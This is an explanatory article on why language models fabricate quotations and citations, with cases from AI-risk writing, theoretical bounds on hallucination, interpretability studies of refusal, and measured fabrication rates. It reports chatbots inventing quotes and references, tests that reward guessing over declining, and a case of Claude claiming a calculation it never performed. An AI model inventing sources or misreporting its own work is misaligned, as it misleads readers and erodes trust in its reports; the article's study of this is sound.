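# Language models fabricating quotations and citations about AI risk

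## What counts as a fabricated quotation or citation

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes attribute quotations to people who never said them or cite articles that don't exist. This has happened repeatedly in writing about artificial intelligence (AI) and its dangers. Some of these quotations and citations are entirely invented. Others are real statements or references that contain errors, and readers have to check for each kind of error differently.

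In an early case, from spring 2023, the New York Times asked several chatbots when it had first reported on "artificial intelligence". *When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate* (Weise and Metz, 2023) reproduces the answers with the newspaper's annotations.

ChatGPT cited a New York Times article dated July 10, 1956, and headlined "Machines Will Be Capable of Learning, Solving Problems, Scientists Predict", about that summer's conference at Dartmouth College. The conference took place, but the article does not exist. Google's Bard cited a front-page story about the same conference, which the Times did not cover. Bard also quoted John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", as saying that the goal was to "build machines with minds, capable of learning and adapting to new situations". The Times found no evidence that he said this. In other chats, Bard cited a 1950 article called "Thinking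 Machines" and a 1955 article called "Machine That Thinks", neither of which exists.

Microsoft's Bing, which searched the web before answering, came closer to a real article. It cited a review by John R. Pierce, dated March 5, 1956, of Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and gave a web address that matched the format of the Times archive but had never existed. The Times had reviewed a book by Wiener on March 4, but it was a different book, and the reviewer was John G. Kemeny.

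The archive's coverage of thinking machines goes back to the 1930s, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" first appears in an article in 1963. Only the paid version of ChatGPT avoided a false answer, by declining to name an article. These results come from the chatbots of early 2023 and don't show how a current model would answer the same question. But journalists and researchers were still cataloguing the same kinds of error in 2025 and 2026.

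### What a model does and what a writer promises

A language model learns to continue text from a very large body of text called its training data. Given the words so far, it estimates which word is likely to come next. For example, given Weise and Metz's phrase "The New York Times is a", a model might supply "newspaper". The model doesn't look up facts in this step. Many products therefore add retrieval, in which software fetches documents, usually by web search, for the model to read before it answers.

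*New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao 2025) uses "hallucination" for output that appears plausible but contains fabricated or inaccurate information. Shao argues that retrieval can reduce such errors but not eliminate them, because the model still writes by predicting words and the retrieved documents may be wrong. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above search results, cited as fact an April Fool's piece about microscopic bees powering computers.

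A writer who puts words between quotation marks promises that the named person used those words. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess AI answers to news questions. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) says a direct quotation must give the exact words in the same order and attribute them to the right speaker. It also warns that verbatim quotations can bring legal liability and that readers expect them to be far more exact than paraphrases. After the technology site Ars Technica retracted a February 2026 story about an AI agent because it contained false quotations, its editor, Ken Fisher, wrote that "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said," as MediaPost reported.

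A writer who gives a reference promises that the work exists, that the details will lead a reader to it, and that it supports the sentence it is attached to. A reference can be right in one of these respects and wrong in another. A quotation can also be real but attributed to the wrong source. Steven Rosenbaum's 2026 book *The Future of Truth* quotes the scholar Meredith Broussard and gives her book *Artificial Unintelligence* as the source, but she said the words in a 2023 radio interview, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*.

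### Errors in quotations

The most obvious error is a fabricated quotation, which attributes words in quotation marks to someone who never said or wrote them. The blog post *ChatGPT makes stuff up* (2023) describes a set of quotations that ChatGPT attributed to a single book, each with a page number. None of them appears in the book, and one is cited to page 97, although the book has only 68 pages.

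A real quotation attributed to the wrong person also counts as fabricated. In an answer recorded in the EBU toolkit, ChatGPT said that Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister, was the one who said this. The attribution to Zelensky is false, even though a search will find the phrase.

A merged quotation combines separate statements into one, some of which may not be genuine. Rosenbaum's book quotes the philosopher Lee McIntyre describing attacks on truth as "a form of ideological supremacy", in which falsehood serves "not to misinform, but to displace truth as a societal value". McIntyre confirmed the first part but said he had never, to his knowledge, used the second phrase. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and acknowledged that the book contained improperly attributed and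 "synthetic" quotes.

Sometimes a model summarizes a real statement, and the summary is published in quotation marks as the speaker's own words. In spring 2026 a New York Times article wrongly quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling politicians who changed parties "turncoats". An AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a quotation, according to the editors' note that Willison (2026) reproduced, and the reporter had not checked it.

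Calling an invented quotation a paraphrase can make the error sound less serious than it is. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor in chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, published invented quotations in his posts. A column in The Irish Times (2026) pointed out that the posts dealt partly with the dangers of AI. Vandermeersch apologized and said he should have presented the lines as paraphrases. One of the people he had misquoted replied in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that there had been no words to paraphrase. That seems right, because if there was no original statement, removing the quotation marks still leaves a false claim about what someone thinks.

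Models can also inherit misattributions by repeating errors already in circulation. Asked about Donald Trump's tariffs, ChatGPT said Justin Trudeau had denounced a "stupid trade war". His actual words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the Radio-Canada journalist who assessed the answer for the EBU thought the mistake probably came from them. Such errors may also originate with AI. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* describes an AI-assisted news story containing an invented remark attributed to the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz, versions of which later appeared in chatbot answers.

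### Errors in references

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist, such as the 1956 article ChatGPT invented. The AI scholar Kate Crawford proposed the word "hallucitation" for it, and Willison (2023) repeated the word approvingly, but most studies use "hallucinated citation".

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 false references that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari classed 66 as entirely invented and 27 as blends of real and false details. One of the 100 comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field close to AI safety that studies what goes on inside neural networks. It cites a nonexistent 2023 article by "Nanda, N.", titled "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2". Neel Nanda is a real researcher who wrote similar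 articles that year.

A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets its details wrong. Another entry in Ansari's set cites MuSR, a paper on testing how well models reason. The entry leaves out two of the paper's authors, adds someone who did not write it, and places it at a 2023 conference, when it appeared at a different one in 2024.

Studies differ on whether such entries count as hallucinated. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats invented papers and corrupted details as two failures of the same kind. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for reference-checking tools, counts any entry with errors in two or more fields, which would include the MuSR entry. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the literature on computing education, counts a reference only if repeated manual searches find no matching publication and some of its details are demonstrably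 false, which would exclude the MuSR entry. Two studies can therefore report different rates for the same papers even if neither has made a mistake.

An unsupported citation looks the most credible because the work exists and every detail of the citation is correct, but the work does not support the claim it is cited for. ChatGPT told an evaluator at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, that a Yle reporter had written about Viktor Orbán weakening the independence of Hungary's courts. The article is real and is about Orbán, but it does not discuss the courts.

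### Which errors are easy to check

How long a quotation takes to check depends largely on whether it comes with a specific location. One with a page number takes a minute if the book is at hand. A fabricated citation that names a journal, volume and pages is nearly as quick to check, since the checker can open that volume and look at those pages. Ansari rated the NeurIPS references by how hard they are to detect, and an entry whose author is "Firstname Lastname" was rated among the easiest.

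Corrupted references are harder to detect, because a checker who recognizes the authors and the year tends to stop there. Ansari ranked a working identifier attached to the wrong details as the hardest type. One such entry lists Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety researcher, as an author of a paper on learning from few examples, but the link opens a real paper with a different title and different authors. A reader who checks only that the link opens a paper will miss the error. An unsupported citation can pass even a full comparison of the details, so a checker can detect it only by reading the cited work.

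Quotations without a source are even harder to check, because the checker has to show that something was never said. A search can bring up the genuine half of a merged quotation, which looks like confirmation, or pages that repeat an inherited misattribution.

An invented quotation is still a fabrication if it is plausible. In 2024 a reporter at the Cody Enterprise, a Wyoming newspaper, resigned after using AI to write stories, and the paper's editor found invented quotations from six people in them. *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes* (Hanson, 2024) reports that the editor called the quotations "very believable" and that those people agreed they sounded like something they would say. McIntyre likewise thought that someone might fairly say the disputed words about his work, "without the quotation marks".

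Asking a chatbot who said a line is a poor substitute for finding the source. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models thousands of quotations and asked who wrote or said each one. Without retrieval, and with step-by-step reasoning off or at its minimum, even leading models named the right person only about a quarter of the time. Accuracy rose with the person's fame, and the quotations were not specifically about AI, so models would probably do better with well-known figures such as Turing or Hinton. Even then, the test would show only that a model can match genuine quotations to the right person, not that it would recognize a false one.

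### Why writing about AI risk is exposed

Arguments about AI risk rely on a few well-known names. The mathematician Alan Turing and the physicist Stephen Hawking both left real warnings about machines outgrowing human control. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 partly to speak about the dangers. A warning attributed to one of them carries more weight than the same sentence from a stranger. Some critics object to this. Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton* complains that people took talk of an emerging superintelligence for fact "based on Hinton's word alone". Because of that weight, a writer who wants a quotation from one of these people may have little reason to doubt it.

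Hinton's genuine statements also resemble one another. In May 2023, he told the New York Times that he could not easily see how to keep bad actors from misusing AI (Fortune, 2023). In October he told 60 Minutes that AI systems "will be able to manipulate people" (Fortune, 2023). Later that month he lectured in Toronto on the existential risks of AI, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. A fabricated quotation along these lines would not surprise anyone who follows the subject, so the fact that a line sounds like Hinton is almost no evidence that he said it.

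All three of those sources are spoken. A book has one text per edition, but an interview may survive as a broadcast, a transcript and several edited excerpts. Someone who finds two versions of a warning can't immediately tell whether a model altered it, a newspaper edited it, or the speaker gave the warning twice in different words.

A brief search of published reports found no documented case of a chatbot inventing a quotation from Turing or Hinton, which is weak evidence that none exists. The question remains open for Hawking. The closest case involving a dead pioneer of AI is the line that Bard attributed to McCarthy, who died in 2011 and could not be asked about it.

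In a comparable case, Coghlan, Randell and O'Boyle (2023), in *ChatGPT's Astonishing Fabrications about Percy Ludgate*, tested ChatGPT on facts about the life of an early Irish designer of computing machines. They point out that Ludgate suits the purpose because so little is known about him, and researchers have studied it so carefully, that any departure is obvious. By contrast, an invented sentence attributed to Turing or Hinton could go unnoticed for a long time, because their words fill books, archives and hours of video.

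The well-documented cases involve living commentators on AI, including the journalist Kara Swisher and the linguist Emily Bender, who could read the quotations attributed to them and say that the words were not theirs.

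## How language models come to invent and merge statements

Herb Lin, a cybersecurity researcher at Stanford University, asked ChatGPT about his own views and career, and it attributed false quotations to him. He published the full exchange with his corrections in *Errors From ChatGPT* (2023). The subject was cybersecurity, not AI risk, but the record is useful because it shows the order in which ChatGPT's statements appeared.

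Lin first asked ChatGPT about his own views on phishing, and it answered in general terms that he had advocated strong passwords. ChatGPT gave no quotation until he asked for a reference. It then produced a passage in quotation marks, supposedly from his 2016 testimony to a House committee, that began "Many breaches occur due to the use of weak passwords". The quotation is false, and Lin never testified to that committee. A hearing with the title ChatGPT cited did take place, and one witness's written testimony mentioned the value of strong passwords.

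### From a name and a subject to a quotation

Once a model has estimated how likely each possible next word is, software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.)

Lin's question supplied a speaker, a subject and a request for proof. An opening quotation mark is likely to come next, and the likely words after it are those security experts use about passwords. The closing mark comes where a statement of that kind would usually end. The model predicts the quotation marks as it does the words, and they don't switch it into copying from a record. The output doesn't show whether the model reproduced the wording from its training data or composed it.

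Language models tend to reproduce famous lines word for word but not obscure ones, because small differences in the probability of each word compound over a sentence. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If a model gives each correct next word in a 20-word quotation a probability of 99.5%, it will reproduce the whole quotation about 90% of the time. At 90% per word, the figure drops to 12%, and at 80% to about 1%.

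These percentages are illustrative, but a model can give each word of a sentence a probability close to 1 if the sentence appears in thousands of articles. If it comes from a single transcript, the probability is usually spread across many other ways of finishing the same thought. Some products always pick the most likely word instead of sampling. They reproduce the whole quotation if every genuine word ranks first, and otherwise make their first error at the first word that doesn't.

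One wrong word also affects the rest of the sentence. The model continues from text that includes the error, so the later words are consistent with the error and the sentence reads smoothly.

Merged quotations can arise in the same way. If a speaker used some of the same phrases in two interviews to give similar warnings, then when a model's output reaches a shared phrase, the continuations from both interviews are likely, and a sentence that began in one can finish in the other. This explanation is inferred from how generation works, not from observing a model produce a particular quotation. If the explanation is right, Hinton's overlapping interviews from 2023 are the kind of material models would merge, and few readers would notice.

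One reference in Lin's transcript looks like a blend of this sort. ChatGPT cited testimony by Lin titled "Worldwide Cyber Threats to America's Critical Infrastructure", given to the Senate Intelligence Committee on February 9, 2016. No such document exists. The committee did hold a hearing that day, at which the director of national intelligence presented a "Worldwide Threat Assessment". The citation's hearing number is also real, but it belongs to a hearing on the safety of cosmetics. Lin concluded that the title conflated his own work with the committee's materials.

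ChatGPT also cited a nonexistent article on diversity in cybersecurity, listing a real journal and a volume, issue and page numbers. Lin looked up the pages and found no such article. His supposed co-author was a real person whom he knew only as a LinkedIn connection. Lin agreed with the views ChatGPT attributed to him and briefly wondered whether he had testified after all.

### Why accurate training data does not prevent errors

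Language models produce some false statements, including misattributions, because they repeat mistakes in their training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proves that errors would remain even if every training example were true. A revised version appeared in Nature in April 2026.

In one of their examples, from May 2025, they asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles, each with a different university and year. All three titles are false. The dissertation is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, from 2001.

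The proof starts from a task that seems easier than writing: labeling a finished statement valid or false. Half of the test statements are valid statements of the kind found in the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be turned into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff. The cutoff is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. A person's birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364.

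If the model gives a wrong date a probability above 1/364, the classifier will wrongly accept that date. The 364 wrong dates share half of the test equally, so this date makes up only 1/728 of it, but the model writes the date more than 1/364 of the time. The model's rate of writing such errors is therefore at least double the classifier's rate of accepting them.

The classifier can also fail by rejecting the true date because the model gives it too little probability. The probability missing from the true date has to go somewhere, and most of the alternatives are wrong. Putting the two cases together gives the bound:

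error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often real text and the model's text fall above the cutoff, and ordinary training on next-word prediction pushes it toward zero. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and δ is 2%, at least 37% of the model's answers must be errors.

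A model should therefore do well where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, and badly where there is none, as with birthdays, which can't be predicted from people's names.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the share of training examples that appear exactly once. For example, of ten statements about people's birthdays, five might be about Einstein, three about another celebrity, and one each about two obscure people. The share that appears once is then 2 in 10, or 20%.

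That share matters because it helps estimate how much the training data leaves out. By a method Alan Turing devised, if 20% of a sample consists of things seen once, roughly 20% of further draws will be things the sample doesn't contain. When asked for a birthday missing from its training data, a model that imitates text in which people state birthdays will tend to state one too, and will nearly always be wrong.

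The usual summary is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model will get at least 20% wrong. The full bound is weaker, because it subtracts several corrections:

error rate ≥ share of one-off facts − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With only ten examples, the third term is so large that the bound guarantees nothing. With a 20% share of one-off facts and a δ of zero, it guarantees an error rate of almost 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. Both bounds apply to a base model, which has finished its first stage of training on text but hasn't yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

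Kalai and colleagues don't analyze quotations, so applying the bound to them is an inference, but it seems reasonable for rare remarks. A speaker's views and style make some sentences more likely than others but don't determine the exact words, and a remark that survives in one transcript is much like a birthday printed in one obituary. The comparison is less exact for an open request such as "a quotation from Hinton about AI risk", because many genuine sentences would satisfy it, although far more false ones would look right. The bound makes no prediction about a line that thousands of pages repeat, or about the capitals of countries.

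Surprisingly, the bound also fails to explain fabricated citations, which are common. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in the Nature version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that publications rarely appear only once, since authors list them on their web pages and CVs and other papers cite them. They suggest that models may fabricate citations because neural networks are poorly suited to the task, storing titles less reliably than a database does.

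Kalai and colleagues' simplest example of a poor fit is an old kind of model that uses only the previous two words to predict the next one. It has to finish two sentences, one about a woman and one about a man, that both break off after "was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but the previous two words are "out of" in both, so the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from. Modern models don't have this limitation, and the example shows only that a model can fail on facts that its training data covers well. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor fit may explain fabricated references, but they don't test this.

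### Why tests reward guessing

After the first stage, developers train a model further, partly to make it admit when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models work against this aim. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and both know 60 of the answers. The cautious model declines the other 40 and scores 60. The other model guesses, gets 4 of the 40 right, and scores 64. It looks better, even though it gave 36 false answers and the cautious model gave none. If the test deducted one point for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score 28 and the cautious model would still score 60.

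The penalty for a wrong answer also determines how confident a model should be before it guesses. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. Under the usual scoring, which has no penalty, any chance above zero is enough. So a model with a 10% chance of giving a speaker's exact words should answer under the usual scoring but decline under any of these penalties.

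Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The Nature version of their paper shows how such scoring favors guessing, using results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, but its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

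These experiments used factual questions and didn't test whether the same pressure encourages models to invent quotations. It plausibly does, since a model can also either answer or decline a request for a quotation.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Chatbots sometimes decline to answer, and researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked inside one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to see what determines whether it answers. Newer models have since replaced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and the circuits that connect them.

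The researchers found that the model declined to answer by default, because a circuit that was active whenever it received a question pushed it toward replying that it lacked the information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activated features for familiar names, which suppressed this circuit, so the model answered. A question about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, didn't activate those features, and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model replied that he played chess.

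The same thing can happen without intervention. If a name is familiar but the model has learned little else about the person, the features may still suppress the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible answer. The researchers found a likely case when they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. When the researchers asked for a paper by a less famous colleague, the model declined without any intervention.

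Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The researchers also had to push features well beyond their ordinary levels to get interesting effects, so it is unclear whether the model normally uses them this way.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested that question on similar features that another team had found in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Strongly activating the "unknown name" feature made the model decline, as the earlier work reported. Che and Li then tested the feature at values it takes on ordinary questions by copying its value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known one. If the feature controlled refusal, the model should have started declining, but its behavior barely changed. The same method detected an effect for a different feature, one tied to refusing instructions,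 so it was capable of finding one.

That result weakens the idea of a single switch, at least in one small model. It is also a good reason not to treat Anthropic's account of Claude as settled, though it doesn't refute that account, which involves groups of features in a different model.

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that models have less trouble detecting the gap than acting on it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten open models. Before a model had written anything, they compared its scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of a refusal. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in every model and on all three sets of questions. But the models still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range from 11% to 41%. The parts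 of the network that favored answering acted early, while those that favored declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the outcome. Strengthening the later parts a thousandfold hardly reduced the false answers.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that a direction in the model's internal activity perfectly separated real names from invented ones, such as the place name "Norlandia". But the same direction made words such as "fictional" less likely and made "The", a typical opening for a fabricated answer, more likely. A model's internal activity can therefore reliably distinguish invented names from real ones even when the model still produces an answer about an invented name.

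Writing about AI risk often involves names such as Turing and Hinton, which every large model has seen many times. If familiarity with a name weakens refusal, as Anthropic's finding suggests, a model may be more likely to supply an obscure quotation from Turing than one from an unknown engineer, even if it has learned neither quotation. Consistent with this, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of how well models recognize names, found that refusals were common for little-known names and close to zero for the best-known ones. Some models never refused and wrote a confident biography for any name.

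These experiments don't show that famous people receive more false quotations overall. They used questions about sports, places, papers and biographies, and none measured invented quotations. Fame also fills the training data with a person's real words, and Berman and colleagues found that models attribute quotations more accurately when the speaker is famous. The danger should be greatest when the name is much more familiar than the particular statement, but this is an inference.

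### What goes wrong when the model can search

Retrieval solves part of the problem because it can give the model the original text. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on systems that link generated text to evidence. In the most common design, the system finds documents before the model writes from them. In a less common design, the system looks for sources after the model has written its answer. This raises the risk of unsupported citations, because the system is searching for a source to attach to an existing claim.

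Only 13% of the surveyed papers deal with quoting sources, while three-quarters deal with citing them. A system can meet the usual standard by linking to the right page, even if it misquotes that page.

A common failure occurs when the software can't read the page. A paywall or a block on automated visitors may leave the model with only a headline, a web address and perhaps a few lines from the search results. The model has still been asked for a quotation, and that is enough material to make up a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues note that the usual scoring also rewards guessing when a search has failed to produce a confident answer. Two of the three question sets used by Nguyen and colleagues supplied the model with text that lacked the information it needed, and models still often leaned toward answering.

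Even when the model can read the page, it may present a summary as a quotation, as happened with Pierre Poilievre and the word "turncoats". The false quotations in the retracted Ars Technica story also came from an AI tool. This error is easier to make with news articles because they mix direct quotations with a reporter's paraphrases, and a small change of grammar turns a paraphrase into a quotation.

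Genuine quotations can also change during editing. When a writer pastes in a draft and asks for tighter prose, the model usually generates the whole passage again, including the quotations. Real speech is often awkward, and a request for smoother text favors more ordinary wording. Models copy text from the prompt much more reliably than they reproduce it from training, but small risks add up. If a model copies each word correctly 99.9% of the time, a 20-word quotation has a 98% chance of being copied exactly. For a book with 50 such quotations, the chance that all of them are copied exactly is only about 37%.

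The 99.9% figure is again only an illustration. The false quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's book could have entered during research, writing or editing. A check before the last round of editing would miss any errors that round introduced.

### Can developers eliminate the fault?

The optimistic explanation is that models invent things because developers reward them for it, and that developers can stop rewarding it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. They tested how this would affect a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

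The safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's score under ordinary scoring. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, and GPT-5's from 49% to 42%. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. At higher penalties, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. These results strongly support changing the tests. The published summary of a talk by co-author Vempala (2025), *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, goes further and presents this kind of scoring as a way to eliminate hallucinations.

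The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim, because the safeguard reduced errors but didn't eliminate them. A model can also give the same wrong answer twice. People who ask a chatbot for a quotation rarely say how confident it should be, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. However, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, though ChatGPT still produces hallucinations.

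*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives one of the proofs behind the pessimistic view that some fabrication is unavoidable. It shows that a model that predicts text well must produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. The cause is statistical, so neither cleaner data nor a different network design would remove it. The paper also notes that a model that gives every possible string some probability will sometimes produce a false one.

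Kalai and colleagues reply that such proofs apply only to base models. Someone could build a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, and the proof doesn't apply to it because it would be badly calibrated in the sense used in the proof. The equivalent for quotations would be a system that copies lines from a checked collection and declines every other request.

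However, few people would call such a system a chatbot. Other theoretical work, cited by Kalai and colleagues, finds that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Developers can eliminate false quotations from a system that is allowed to decline often enough, but the proofs give good reason to doubt that they can do so in a system that answers almost everything from what it learned in training.

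A different objection is that "error" is the wrong description, because the output was never aimed at truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who cares and wants to hide the truth. The best argument for applying the term to language models is that next-word training rewards likely text, and a model produces genuine and fabricated quotations by the same steps. Anthropic used Frankfurt's term for a case in which Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation.

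However, the internal signals that Nguyen and colleagues measured do track whether a question has an answer, and models in the Nature experiment declined to answer more often when the stated penalty was higher. Training can evidently make output depend on how likely it is to be correct. Defenders of Frankfurt's term can answer that the models are only responding to a score, and that a signal with too little influence on the output doesn't amount to concern for truth. They are right about the base model's process, but not about every system built on such a model, because the output of a system that quotes only after matching the words to a source does depend on whether the quotation is genuine.

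The choice of name depends partly on this dispute. "Hallucination" is the standard term, although Kalai and colleagues note that it differs fundamentally from the human experience. "Lie" implies an intention to deceive, which the statistical account doesn't require. Some researchers prefer "confabulation", a word from psychology for false memories that people produce without meaning to deceive. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it more narrowly, for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that are arbitrary or change when someone repeats the question. That definition fits a quotation composed on the spot, which may differ each time, but not an inherited misattribution, which a model may repeat word for word because the false version is common in its training data.

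## How often models fabricate, and how much gets published

Published rates for fabricated citations range from under 1% to over 98%, mostly because researchers measure two different things. Some ask language models for references and count how many of the works don't exist, while others count how many of the works cited in finished papers don't exist.

Nearly all the measurements come from medicine, computer science or research literature in general. Applying them to writing about AI risk is an inference, apart from one partial result from a 2025 conference.

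### Asking a model for a reference

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models from eight developers, the newest released in May 2026. They deleted one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models, which had no web search, to supply its title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. They then searched four indexes of scholarly work, including PubMed and Google Scholar, for each title the models gave.

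The share of all responses, including refusals, that contained a fabricated citation ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. A citation counted as fabricated if its title matched no paper in any of the four indexes, so references with a real title but wrong details were not counted.

Counting refusals as responses greatly lowers the fabrication rate for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined, and 13.0% of its responses were fabrications. Opus 4.8 therefore had the lowest fabrication rate with refusals included, even though the references it gave were less likely to exist than Sonnet 4.5's.

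Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabrications. That average depends heavily on which models the researchers chose, and they included several small ones. When they tested models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest produced the fewest references that led to a real paper.

Models also often gave wrong details for real papers. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the list of authors only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with every detail correct in 54.6% of its responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers about as often but got every detail right in only 19.9% of its responses.

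The choice of passages may have raised these rates. In 50 of the 69, the deleted reference was one the researchers had already identified as fabricated in the published paper. The models mostly fabricated new references rather than repeating the old ones, but claims that were previously given a false reference may have little real literature behind them. However, the test counted any real paper as a success, even if it didn't support the passage, so these rates exclude unsupported citations to real papers.

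Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for lists of references in four fields and collected 69,557 citations. By the paper's main measure, the share of hallucinated citations ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate was lowest in AI and natural language processing (26.6%), followed by biomedicine (39.4%), climate and environmental science (41.8%), and structural engineering (50.1%). Naser attributes the difference to training data containing far more text about AI papers than about structural engineering, which publishes mainly in subscription journals.

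The main measure overstates fabrication, however. Naser's software scored each citation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a database record and counted everything below 80 as hallucinated. Of the citations below 80, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, which usually means a real paper with some details wrong. When another model searched the web for 75 citations in that band, it classified 71 as genuine.

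Counting that band as real lowers the range to 9.3–23.8% and the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. Only about 2.5% of citations had no detectable resemblance to a real publication, so the 56.8% figure greatly overstates the share of invented papers.

Three of Naser's other findings help explain when fabrication happens:

- Every model did worse when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. (The average rates reported for the two requests, 74.1% and 55.0%, are both higher than the overall 41.7%, so they can't describe the same full set of citations. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.)
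- The models gave no formal references at all in 3,030 responses to questions that didn't ask for any. Herb Lin's exchange with ChatGPT followed the same pattern.
- Real references tended to recur and invented ones didn't. A title that only one model produced matched a database record 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that at least three models produced.

Older experiments on older models had similar results. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work from 2023 to 2025 and found fabrication rates from 19.9% to 91.4%, a range that is now mainly of historical interest.

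### Asking for the details of a known paper

Many people who use a model for references already know which paper they want and need only the details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on this task, all with access to web search. Each request gave the title and first author of one of 931 real papers and asked for a complete entry in BibTeX, a file format for storing references.

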